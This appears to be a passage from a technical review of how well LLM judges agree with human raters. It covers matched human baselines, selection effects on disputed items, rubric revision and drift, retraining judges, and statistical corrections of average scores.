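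Pooling helps even a judge that reads carefully, because a pooled label contains less random error than one person's rating. Suppose each person's rating is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and the two vary equally. Two people's ratings then correlate at 0.50. Now take a judge that is exactly as accurate as one person. Its correlation with the average of *K* people is

1 / √(2(1 + 1/*K*)),

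which is 0.65 for five people. If we compare 0.65 with 0.50, the judge seems better than a human, although it is only equal to one. The fair comparison is between each person and the average of the other four, which gives 0.63.

Real data show a similar advantage. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models' labels with those of three human coders. Using the coders' majority vote instead of their individual labels raised the models' agreement by an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha.

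### Comparing a judge with a held-out human

*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the practice of reporting a judge's agreement separately for clear and disputed items. One of its tests used Claude 3 Sonnet on a dataset in which five people had decided whether one sentence follows from another. Overall, the model's alpha with the human majority was 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 among the people. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the model's alpha was only 0.83. On the disputed items, where no more than three of the five chose the same label, its alpha was 0.37, compared with 0.04 among the people.

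Elangovan and colleagues concluded that items on which people disagree make a model falsely appear to judge as well as a human. But the comparison still favored the model, because it measured the model's agreement with the raters' pooled majority label and people's agreement with one another.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. They reanalysed three software-engineering datasets, using the published scores of the best-performing judge from each original study.

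| Dataset | Items | Raters per item | Judge | Disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of code | 1,163 | 3 | GPT-4-turbo | 36% to 70% not unanimous, depending on criterion and language |
| Commit messages (programmers' notes on a change to the code) | 400 | 6 | GPT-4 | Ratings at least two points apart on 45% (what changed) and 50% (why) |
| Readability of code | 124 | 9 | Mistral Large | 52% with no majority for the median rating |

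For the human baseline, the researchers held out each rater in turn and compared that person's scores with the median of the others. The gap is this matched baseline minus the judge's alpha with the pooled label, so a positive gap means the human raters showed higher agreement than the judge.

With the change of baseline, the judge no longer looked better than a person at rating readability. Mistral Large's alpha with the pooled label was 0.28, which was higher than the raters' 0.23 with one another but lower than the held-out raters' 0.40. The result also reversed for GPT-4's scores of how well a commit message explains the reason for a change, where alpha was 0.75 for the judge, 0.69 among the raters and 0.78 for the held-out raters.

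In all nine comparisons, the best original judge scored below the matched baseline overall, by 0.03 to 0.30. The readability gap could be due to chance, because there were only 124 snippets. The baseline is less useful for the code summaries, because holding out one of three raters leaves only two to form the median.

#### Selecting items by their disagreement

Even after this correction, a judge can still appear to beat people on disputed items because of how the researchers pick those items. Suppose three equally good raters each give a 2, 3 or 4 at random, and we keep only the answers on which the first two differ. Those two never agree on the answers we keep. The third rater, who like any judge played no part in the selection, agrees with each of them a third of the time and so looks like the best of the three.

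He and colleagues used two controls for this, a split panel and a matched baseline. In the split panel, three of the six commit-message raters decided which messages were disputed, and the other three supplied the baseline. The researchers repeated this for all 20 ways of choosing the first three. Before these controls, the scores for explaining the reason gave GPT-4 a lead of 0.24 over the raters' agreement with one another on disputed messages. The matched baseline cut the lead to 0.06, and the split panel cut it to 0.03, close to zero.

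The second control used a person as the judge. For the code summaries, the researchers held out one rater as the judge and used the other two to determine which summaries were disputed. In rating how well the disputed summaries covered the code's content, the human judge led the matched baseline by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's leads on the same summaries were 0.26 and 0.30. By this measure, an ordinary rater also appeared superhuman, and by a wider margin than the model.

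Selection can also make a judge look worse, because human raters agree perfectly on unanimous items by definition. When the researchers sorted the commit messages without using the held-out rater's score, human agreement on the clearest messages fell from 1 to 0.93 for describing the change and 0.76 for explaining it. GPT-4 was still significantly below both figures, so its errors on clear cases are stronger evidence against it than its results on disputed cases are in its favour. On the disputed explanations it did about as well as one more human rater, which might justify counting its score as an extra vote but not letting it make the final decision. He et al. recommend that people continue to review disputed items.

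#### Three newer judges

He and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 with the prompts from the original studies. The table gives each judge's alpha with the pooled label.

| Criterion | Matched human baseline | Best original judge | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary content, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Summary content, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
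| Summary conciseness, Java | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Summary conciseness, Python | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Summary fluency, Java | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Summary fluency, Python | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit message, what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message, why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

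All three judges were significantly below the matched baseline on every criterion. Opus 4.8 beat the older judge on four of the nine criteria, and the other two each did so on two.

The newer models' lower scores don't show that they understand code less well, because the original studies chose the judge and prompt that did best on these same items, which favors the older judges. Some of the shortfall may also be due to severity, which a simple offset could correct. The scores do fit Yu and colleagues' finding that a newer model can agree less with people when the prompt stays the same.

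For ranking judges, He and colleagues propose a single score that gives disputed items less weight. For each item, let *C* be the average distance between two human ratings, *D* the average distance between the judge's score and the human ratings, and *R* the same distance for a scorer that draws scores at random from the overall human distribution. The item's weight *w* is *R* − *C*, or zero if that is negative, and the score is

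HCA = Σ*w*(*R* − *D*) / Σ*w*(*R* − *C*).

Human-ceiling agreement (HCA) is 0 for a judge that does no better than random scores and 1 for a judge that is as close to the raters as they are to one another. If all five scores are equally common overall, the answer rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 has a *C* of 2 and an *R* of 1.6, so its weight is zero and the judge gets no credit for scoring it 3.

GPT-4 scored 0.87 on explaining the reason for a change, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.80, Opus 4.8 0.76 and GPT-5.5 0.75. Disputed messages were half of the items but had only 17% of the weight. HCA is therefore useful for checking a judge on clear cases, but a team that cares about disputed answers would have to examine those separately.

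### When more than one rating is acceptable

All these comparisons assume that a rating expresses the rater's full view. But a rater who has to choose between "toxic" and "not toxic" may think either answer is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It compares forced choices, where the rater must pick one option, with response sets, where the rater ticks every option they consider reasonable.

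Suppose 60 of 100 comments are clear and everyone labels them alike. The table shows what happens with the other 40.

| | Human raters | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options they find reasonable | Both | Both | Only "not toxic" |
| Forced choice | "Not toxic" | "Toxic" | "Not toxic" |
| Agreement with humans on all 100, forced choice | | 60% | 100% |
| Agreement with humans on all 100, response sets | | 100% | 60% |

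Judge A finds the same comments ambiguous as people do, but picks the opposite label when it has to choose one. Judge B misses the ambiguity but happens to pick the same label as people. A company that wants to hide anything that could reasonably count as toxic needs Judge A, but a test based on forced choices would select Judge B.

Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. They selected judges by their agreement with people, then measured how well those judges filtered content and estimated how common a property was. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets, though on some tasks both methods selected the same judge.

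*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the study, reports one of the larger reversals, which concerned the fluency of summaries. One forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

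The main weakness is that nobody collected response sets from people. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers varied the probability that a person who had picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They based the range on the judges, which they could test in both formats. For fluency, the judges' probabilities ran from about 0.10 to 0.53. When the assumed probability for people was below 0.2 or 0.3, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the full spread of human and model choices, did nearly as well as response sets. The 31% therefore shows how much the format can matter, but a team would need its own data to find out whether it matters for them.

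Those data take fairly little work to collect. In the simulations, asking for both formats on only 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. A clearly defined "maybe" option can also solve the problem, because it gives a rater who finds both answers reasonable a single correct choice.

### Disputed cases and ordinary traffic

A set that contains only disputed cases can't show how accurate a judge is in normal use. Suppose the bank's judge is right on 95 of the 100 agreed conversations in its set and on 60 of the 100 disputed ones. The disputed cases alone give an accuracy of 60%, and the whole set gives 77.5%. Since each agreed case represents nine conversations, the estimate for the original 1,000 is

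(9 × 95 + 60) / 1,000 = 91.5%.

The bias can be just as large when judges rather than people decide which cases are disputed. On the 506 human-labelled cases in RubricEval, Pan and colleagues found that four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed, but their majority was right only 69.5% of the time when they disagreed. On the full benchmark, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on satisfied and unsatisfied requirements) fell from 84.4% on the easy subset to 56.0% on the hard one, where guessing would give 50%. Models labelled the cases in both subsets, and the researchers discarded those that stayed ambiguous, so even the hard subset leaves out the most disputed cases.

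Judges that score about the same on easy cases can still differ on hard ones. Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b scored 89.9% and 89.6% on the easy subset, but 63.9% and 75.9% on the hard one. A random sample of mostly easy cases would therefore do little to help a team choose between them, although the hard subset would be misleading as a measure of a chatbot's average quality.

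## Trials of rewriting rubrics and retraining judges from disagreements

If a disagreement set shows that the judge is wrong, the team can rewrite the rubric or retrain the judge. Either change can also turn correct verdicts into wrong ones, so each revision needs its own test.

### The revision loop

A careful revision has six steps:

1. Collect disputed cases and set some of them aside for testing.
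2. Find the clause in the rubric that led to each error.
3. Reword the clause or add scored examples.
4. Test the new rubric on the cases set aside.
5. Count the verdicts that were right before and are wrong now.
6. Deploy the new rubric, record its version and rescore the anchor set.

Suppose the rubric for the bank's chatbot contains the clause "Thoroughness: one point for each relevant detail, up to five." This clause rewards length indirectly, because every extra sentence is another chance to earn a point. A customer asks how to replace a lost card. The human graders think the answer should tell the customer to block the card, order a new one in the app, and expect a $10 fee.

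The team replaces the clause with "Completeness: 5 if the answer contains everything the customer needs in order to act, 3 if one needed item is missing, 1 if more are missing. Further details don't change the score." The table shows how the two clauses score four answers.

| Answer | Details it contains | Human score | Old clause | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and complete | The three needed | 5 | 3 | 5 |
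| Long and complete | The three needed, delivery time, card design | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Long but incomplete | Ordering, fee, delivery time, card design, choosing a PIN | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Cut short | Blocking the card | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The new clause matches the human scores, but the team wrote it while looking at these answers. It may fail when a customer asks how overpaying a mortgage works, because the judge could give a 5 to a single sentence that is enough to act on, while the graders expect an explanation. The test cases should therefore include both padded answers and answers that leave something out. Otherwise the team could replace a bias towards long answers with a bias towards short ones, as happened with some of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested.

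It can be hard to find the rubric clause responsible for a disagreement. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, describe a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets only if it asks no follow-up questions. In their test, the user had already supplied all the information, and the bad answer consisted only of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer should fail, but recorded the criterion as met. A team that saw only the score might rewrite the definition of a follow-up question, even though the model had applied it correctly.

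The fifth step matters because accuracy can stay the same even when many verdicts change. When Soumik gave GPT-4o the combined prompt on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, 42 wrong verdicts became right and 39 right ones became wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4, 69 became right and 23 became wrong.

A rubric can also help on one kind of answer and hurt on another. Adding a five-criterion rubric to the plain prompt raised Llama 3.3 70B's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 65% to 67%, which could be chance. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the same rubric lowered its accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%. That drop is harder to attribute to chance, but it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the 20 such comparisons Soumik ran.

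### Grading changes the criteria

The loop assumes that the graders know what they want, but the study that introduced the idea of criteria drift found that they often don't. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine practitioners used EvalGen to build checks for a program that used GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from a tweet. EvalGen had GPT-4 propose criteria and write several possible checks for each, either as code or as a judge prompt. The practitioners gave outputs a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched their grades.

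Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first rejected any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another said "I think it's hard to know until you see it" when deciding whether "Nike" was acceptable for a tweet that said "#Nike".

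People need criteria to grade outputs, but they have to grade outputs to work out their criteria. One participant twice mentioned giving a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, just to be consistent with earlier grades. A judge that disagreed with those grades might have been closer to the participant's real opinion.

In the revision loop, the team therefore has to regrade old cases and relabel its anchors whenever a clause's meaning changes. It also has to decide whether a change clarifies the standard or lowers it. Changing "all" to "most" made the criterion fit what the model happened to produce, so a higher pass rate afterwards wouldn't show that the model had improved.

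Shankar and colleagues doubt that grading criteria ever settle completely, because the criteria depend on the outputs people see. Their evidence is limited, since the sessions lasted at most 75 minutes and most participants graded a task the researchers had chosen. Graders who have used the same rubric for years may change their criteria less often.

### The same edit on two judges

The same rubric edit can help one judge and hurt another. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B mark student essays on five criteria, scoring each criterion in a separate call. They then added background information and three example essays (one strong, one average and one weak) to the judges' rubric. The human raters had used the original rubric.

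The table gives Kendall's tau between the judge and the human raters on one set of argumentative essays.

| Criterion | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, edited | Llama, original | Llama, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Organisation | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Word choice | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Conventions | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

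The edit significantly improved GPT-4o's agreement with the human ratings on all five criteria and significantly reduced Llama's on three. GPT-4o had started further from those ratings, so it may have had more room to improve. A team that changes its judge model should therefore retest its old rubric edits, because they may not help the new model.

### Revising and testing on the same cases

One of the largest reported gains from rewriting a rubric comes from *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), which used Gemini 3.7 Flash as a judge to help train an AI moderator for group chats. The judge compares two moves the moderator could make at a given moment in a conversation, one of which may be to stay silent. Revising the rubric raised the judge's agreement with human verdicts from a kappa of 0.29 to 0.70.

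The human verdicts came from 20 annotators, who cast four votes on each of 50 moments. Studying where they agreed and disagreed, the researchers noticed that people first considered how the conversation was going. The new rubric therefore makes the judge classify the conversation as one of six states, such as productive, confused or stalled, and quote evidence before it looks at the moves. The rubric also limits the score for certain faults. For example, a move that misdescribes the discussion can get at most 2 out of 5 for content.

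These are sensible changes, but the kappa of 0.70 comes from the same 50 moments that the researchers used to revise the rubric, and they describe no separate test. To see how much this can matter, suppose a team writes ten drafts of a rubric, and each would be right 70% of the time on new cases. On 50 cases, chance alone gives each draft's accuracy a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.065.

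The best of ten independent draws is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best draft will score about 80% on those cases, the same as the revised GUIDE judge's raw agreement. Real drafts make many of the same errors, which reduces this effect. The improvement may therefore be real, but 0.70 is probably too high an estimate for new conversations.

The judge agreed with the annotators at every moment where at least three of the four had voted the same way. All ten of its misses were at moments without such a majority, which the researchers had recorded as ties. The perfect record on clear cases could mean that the rubric is good, or that the researchers had fitted it to those cases. Testing the judge on another 50 moments, with new votes, would help show which.

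Some indirect evidence supports the revised judge. Liu and colleagues used it to train a moderator, which they tested on 154 new groups. Participants reported less friction than earlier groups had with moderators that followed expert-written prompts, and the new moderator spoke about 25% less often. These results suggest that the judge rewarded something people value, but they don't measure how well the judge agrees with people.

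If a team skips this work, the judge can teach a model rules that no annotator endorsed. When the researchers used the judge with the first rubric for training, the moderator learned that it had to speak after a fixed number of turns. A judge with a length bias could likewise teach a chatbot to pad its answers.

### Repeated revision in a changing stream

A team that keeps revising its rubric can fit it so closely to the current data that the judge does badly when the incoming data changes. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) simulated this in November 2026 with 600 German and English online shopping conversations. The judges, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4 26B, scored each turn from 1 to 5 for how free it was of bias and stereotypes. The reference score was the average of three human ratings.

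Each simulated stream had 500 turns. The system revised the judge's prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, and the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. The researchers tried five optimisers, alone and in combination:

- **Rubric Synthesis** has GPT-5.4 write twelve new rubrics, six from scratch and six based on the current one. It tests them and the current rubric on a small batch of scored cases and keeps the best.
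- **GEPA** has a language model reflect on the judge's past results and propose new prompts. It keeps prompts that do well on different groups of cases.
- **SIMBA** repeatedly adds a rule or changes the examples in the prompt.
- **Two search methods**, simulated annealing and a tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), leave the instructions alone and look for the best set of scored examples.

The table shows results for one of the three kinds of stream. Each figure is the median reduction in error over three streams, compared with the starting prompt. A negative figure means the revised prompt did worse.

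| Judge and method | Before the shift | Just after it | After the next revision | End of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, Rubric Synthesis (medium) | 55% | −78% | −106% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA then TPE | 57% | 14% | 24% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 26B, Rubric Synthesis (large) | 51% | −22% | −20% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 26B, SIMBA (medium) | 53% | 29% | 47% | 52% |

Before the shift, Rubric Synthesis more than halved the error of both judges. After the shift, GPT-5.4-nano did much worse with its revised prompt than it would have with its original one. The next revision didn't help, and the judge's error was then about twice what it would have been with the original prompt. With the last revision, the judge again did clearly better than with the original prompt, though by a smaller margin than before the shift.

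The published figures imply that the untouched prompt's average error fell from about 0.8 points to 0.6 when the stream changed, while the revised rubric's error rose from 0.36 to 1.10. The later turns therefore weren't harder in themselves. Kleinkop and colleagues think the rubric may have become specialised to the earlier turns, but they didn't test this.

The way the system chose its rubrics probably slowed the recovery. At turn 265, it wrote new candidates using turns 164 to 265, about half of which came from before the shift. It then chose among them using turns 96 to 163, all from before the shift, so it picked the rubric that worked best on the old stream. The selection batches were also small, with 16 cases for the medium version and 32 for the large one, so chance could easily determine which of the thirteen candidates won.

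Rubric Synthesis didn't always fail after a shift. On a second kind of stream, the medium version was 12% worse than the untouched prompt just after the change, and on the third it was 27% better. The methods that could add examples did better on the stream in the table, but they can use many tokens. The medium version of SIMBA used about 18.7 million tokens with Gemma in an earlier test, or roughly 37,000 per turn in the stream.

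Revising sooner also helped. In a smaller test with GPT-5.4-nano, the system started a revision whenever the average error over 20 turns reached 0.4 points. This reduced the error of medium Rubric Synthesis over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47.

A real team couldn't react this quickly, because the simulation supplied a human score for every turn as soon as the judge had scored it. A company with that much human feedback would have little need for a judge. In practice, human scores arrive late and cover only a few conversations, so a badly specialised rubric could stay in use for much longer. The system also couldn't learn which turns people disagree about, because the ratings were averaged.

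### Revising a rubric without human labels

Since human labels are expensive, a team might look for unclear rubric clauses by checking where several judges disagree. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They used news summaries from SummEval, medical conversations from HealthBench and chatbot dialogues from USR.

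Claude Opus 5.5 acted as editor without seeing any human labels. It split the SummEval and USR rubrics into short clauses; HealthBench already had 34 separate criteria. The five judges marked a development sample as passing or failing each clause. For each quality being scored, such as fluency, the researchers picked the clauses on which pairs of judges disagreed most often, up to half of the clauses and to a maximum of five. The editor rewrote these clauses after seeing the disputed cases and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it added examples that the judges had unanimously passed or unanimously failed.

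#### The random-clause control

Agreement might rise after such an edit whichever clauses were chosen, because almost any rewrite that adds examples might help. Han and Kim therefore made a second version, in which the same editor rewrote 23 clauses drawn at random from those they hadn't selected, the same number as in the first. If choosing the disputed clauses matters, the first version should raise agreement more than the second.

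On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised Krippendorff's alpha among the judges from 0.577 with the original rubric to 0.646, while rewriting random clauses lowered it slightly to 0.572. The extra examples can't explain the difference, since the editor attached examples to more of the random clauses (16) than the disputed ones (12).

The judges' agreement with people didn't improve. The table gives the changes from the original rubric, with 95% intervals for human agreement. The measure of agreement is Kendall's tau for SummEval, a rank correlation for USR, and, for HealthBench, an F1 score that gives equal weight to accuracy on each of the two possible verdicts.

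| Dataset | Agreement among judges | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | −0.007 (−0.037 to +0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.005 (−0.011 to +0.023) |

The fall on HealthBench isn't significant after correction for the study's nine main tests. The method also had little chance to help there, because the five rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the cases. The SummEval result is more informative because it came from a preregistered study with 129,770 judge calls in total, and its interval rules out all but a small gain in agreement with humans.

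On all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly more when random rubric clauses were rewritten than when disputed ones were. Each difference could be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that resolving disputes among judges makes them agree more with people.

Han and Kim think this happens because the method can find an ambiguous clause but can't tell which reading the human raters had in mind. For example, if three of the five judges think a reply is "complete" once it answers the question, the editor may write that reading into the rubric, and all five will then agree. But if the bank's graders also expect the reply to give the next step, the two judges that were right will now be wrong. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses and a few human labels to decide what those clauses should mean.

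#### Judges that share a standard

Judges can agree with one another as much as people do and still apply a different standard from people. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages. The judges were DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok-4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the average correlation for pairs of judges, pairs of human raters, and pairs of one judge and one human rater.

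| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Task quality covers requirements that a rater can check, and on this criterion the judges come close to human agreement. On the two criteria that the researchers class as subjective, the judges' ratings have something in common that people's ratings don't. Agreement among the judges is therefore a better sign of accuracy when a criterion has a checkable answer, though the study has only one such criterion.

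Averaging several judges closes only part of the gap between a single judge and a human rater. On linguistic acceptability, a single judge's scores correlate at about 0.25 with the average of two people's scores, compared with about 0.38 for the mean of all five judges and 0.43 for a third person. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only about 0.40, but this is extrapolated from five judges, and the remaining gap is small.

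### Changing the judge's weights

A team with access to the model can train it on human scores instead of editing its instructions. To see what training changes, Mukherjee and colleagues treat a judge's scores as an arrow. They subtract the average score and take the score of each answer as one coordinate. The cosine of the angle θ between a judge's arrow **s** and the human arrow **h** is then the Pearson correlation *r* between their scores:

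cos θ = (**s** · **h**) / (|**s**| |**h**|) = *r*.

When training makes the judge use more of the scale, its correlation with human scores improves only if its pattern of higher and lower scores also moves closer to the human pattern.

One trial fine-tuned Sarvam-M 24B, Gemma 3 27B and Aya Expanse 32B on human labels to judge medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Before training, the judges' scores were about a third as spread out as human scores. Afterwards they were slightly more spread out than human scores, but their average correlation with human scores had risen only from 0.08 to 0.13. At most 3.5% of the change in the judges' scores was in the direction of the human scores.

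That percentage understates the turn because it refers to squared length. A component with 3.5% of the squared length has 19% of the length. The dataset also merges the ratings of 15 annotators without recording who gave which, so nobody can tell how high a correlation a person would have reached. The finding that training mostly affected the spread still holds, so a trained judge can produce scores that look much more human without ranking the answers much better.

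Adding human-rated examples to the prompt of a trained Sarvam-M judge raised its correlation to 0.18, compared with 0.12 for an untrained GPT-5.5. Mapping a trained judge's scores onto the human scale didn't produce the same gain. Sarvam-M was the only trained judge the researchers tested with the examples, so the result may not hold for other models.

#### Newer answers and new questions

A fine-tuned judge can also go out of date while its weights stay the same, because the models it scores improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, using mathematics problems with known answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B to pick the correct solution from a pair. The older solutions came from models that solved about 25% of the problems, and the newer ones from models that solved about 45%.

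Let *A*(train, test) be a judge's accuracy when it is trained on one set of solutions and tested on another. A verdict counts as correct only if the judge picks the right solution in both orders. The two main measures are

loss on newer solutions = *A*(old, old) − *A*(old, new)

gain from retraining = *A*(new, new) − *A*(old, new).

Every judge trained on older solutions was worse at judging newer ones, under all three training methods. Retraining on newer solutions always helped. The gain was smallest with plain imitation of correct verdicts and largest with direct preference optimisation, where it reached 7.6 percentage points for Mistral 24B.

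Part of the loss must come from the mismatch between the training and test solutions. If the loss arose only because mistakes by better models are harder to spot, judges trained on newer solutions should also be more accurate on the older ones. With one exception, they were less accurate on those.

A team that retrains its judge may still need the new judge to grade older answers, for example to extend a long-running chart. Judges trained only on newer solutions did nearly as well on older ones as the judges they replaced, and sometimes better. Continuing to train the old judge on newer solutions also worked, and for two of the three models it did about as well on newer solutions as training from scratch.

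Singh and colleagues also tested the judges on new solutions to problems from the training set and on solutions to problems the judges had never seen. Nearly all the judges did worse on the unseen problems, and Mistral 24B, the largest model, had the largest drop. A team that trains a judge on its disagreement set should therefore hold out whole questions for testing. If it holds out only some answers to each question, the test will overstate how good the judge is.

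Neither study trained judges specifically on disputed cases, so we don't know whether they are better training material than a random sample of the same size. They may well be worse for a judge trained on pooled labels, since these labels are least reliable where people disagree.

### Length bias before and after a revision

No known trial has measured a judge's verbosity bias before and after a rubric revision based on human disagreements. The closest evidence comes from Soumik's test, in which the combined prompt moved most judges towards longer answers. But that prompt added both a rubric and step-by-step analysis, and Soumik had not written the rubric in response to disputed cases.

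A proper trial could combine parts of these studies. The team would use one set of disputed cases to revise a clause such as the bank's thoroughness rule, then apply the old and revised rubrics to new answers in padded, original and shortened forms. People would rate every version too. A third rubric, with an unrelated clause rewritten, would show whether any edit has the same effect. The trial would also need more than Soumik's 50 expansion pairs. Using 400 would reduce the margin of error on the bias score from about ±0.27 to about ±0.10.

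## Correcting average scores with a small human-labelled sample

A team can also leave its judge unchanged and correct the average score. People label a small sample of the answers, and the team uses the judge's errors on that sample to adjust the judge's average over all the answers. This can give an accurate pass rate or mean score, but it doesn't correct the verdict on any single answer.

### A judge that passes or fails answers

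Suppose the bank's judge passes or fails each conversation. Its sensitivity *q*₁ is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity *q*₀ is the share of bad answers that it fails. If a share θ of the answers is good, the judge passes

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

The first term counts the good answers it passes and the second the bad ones. Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

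Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 70% of answers, the corrected rate is 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%. The raw figure is only three points off because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If only 30% of the answers were good, the same judge would pass 48%.

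The correction is unbiased if the team knows both rates exactly and they hold for the answers being scored. In practice the team estimates the rates from labelled answers, which leaves a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. The uncertainty comes from judging a limited number of answers and from estimating the two rates. Both sources of error are divided by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, known as Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In simulations where both rates were 0.6 (*J* = 0.2), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that this correction's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the best alternatives.

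Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as the labelled sample. The correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six chatbots, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

### Prediction-powered inference

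Prediction-powered inference also works for scores on a scale. The estimate is

mean judge score on all answers + mean of (human − judge) on a random labelled sample.

Suppose people label 200 of the bank's conversations. The judge passes 20 that they fail and fails 13 that they pass, so the mean difference is −7/200, or −3.5 points, and the estimate is 66.5%. (The monitor in *Who Drifted* corrects its cheap judge in a similar way, with a strong judge in place of the people.)

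This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being scored. With *N* judged answers and a separate sample of *n* labelled ones, its variance is

Var(judge) / *N* + Var(human − judge) / *n*.

Judge calls are cheap, so the second term is usually the larger one. If the judge is poor, it can exceed the variance of the human labels alone. A tuned version called PPI++ therefore gives the judge less weight when its scores correlate poorly with the labels.

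The table gives the 95% margins of error for the bank's judge with 200 random labels and a practically unlimited number of judge scores.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.5 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | ±8.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.1 points |

Here the sensitivity and specificity correction gives a worse estimate than the human labels alone. It uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores how many of the labelled answers were good. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of seven judges was accurate enough for their correction to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

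### Which answers to label

Teams often label the answers they are most curious about, which can bias the estimate. Suppose the bank's judge passes 7,000 of 10,000 conversations, and people label 100 of the passes and 100 of the fails. They find 14 bad answers among the passes and 22 good ones among the fails. The unweighted average difference between the human and judge labels is +8/200, or 4 points, which moves the estimate from 70% to 74%, away from the true 67%. Sensitivity and specificity calculated from the same 200 answers would give 85%.

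As with the bank's disagreement set, the team has to weight each case by the number of conversations it represents. That is 70 for a labelled pass and 30 for a labelled fail, so the correct adjustment is (22 × 30 − 14 × 70) / 10,000, or −3.2 points, which gives 66.8%. In general, the team divides each difference by the probability π that it would select that answer for labelling:

estimate = [Σ judge + Σ (human − judge) / π] / *N*.

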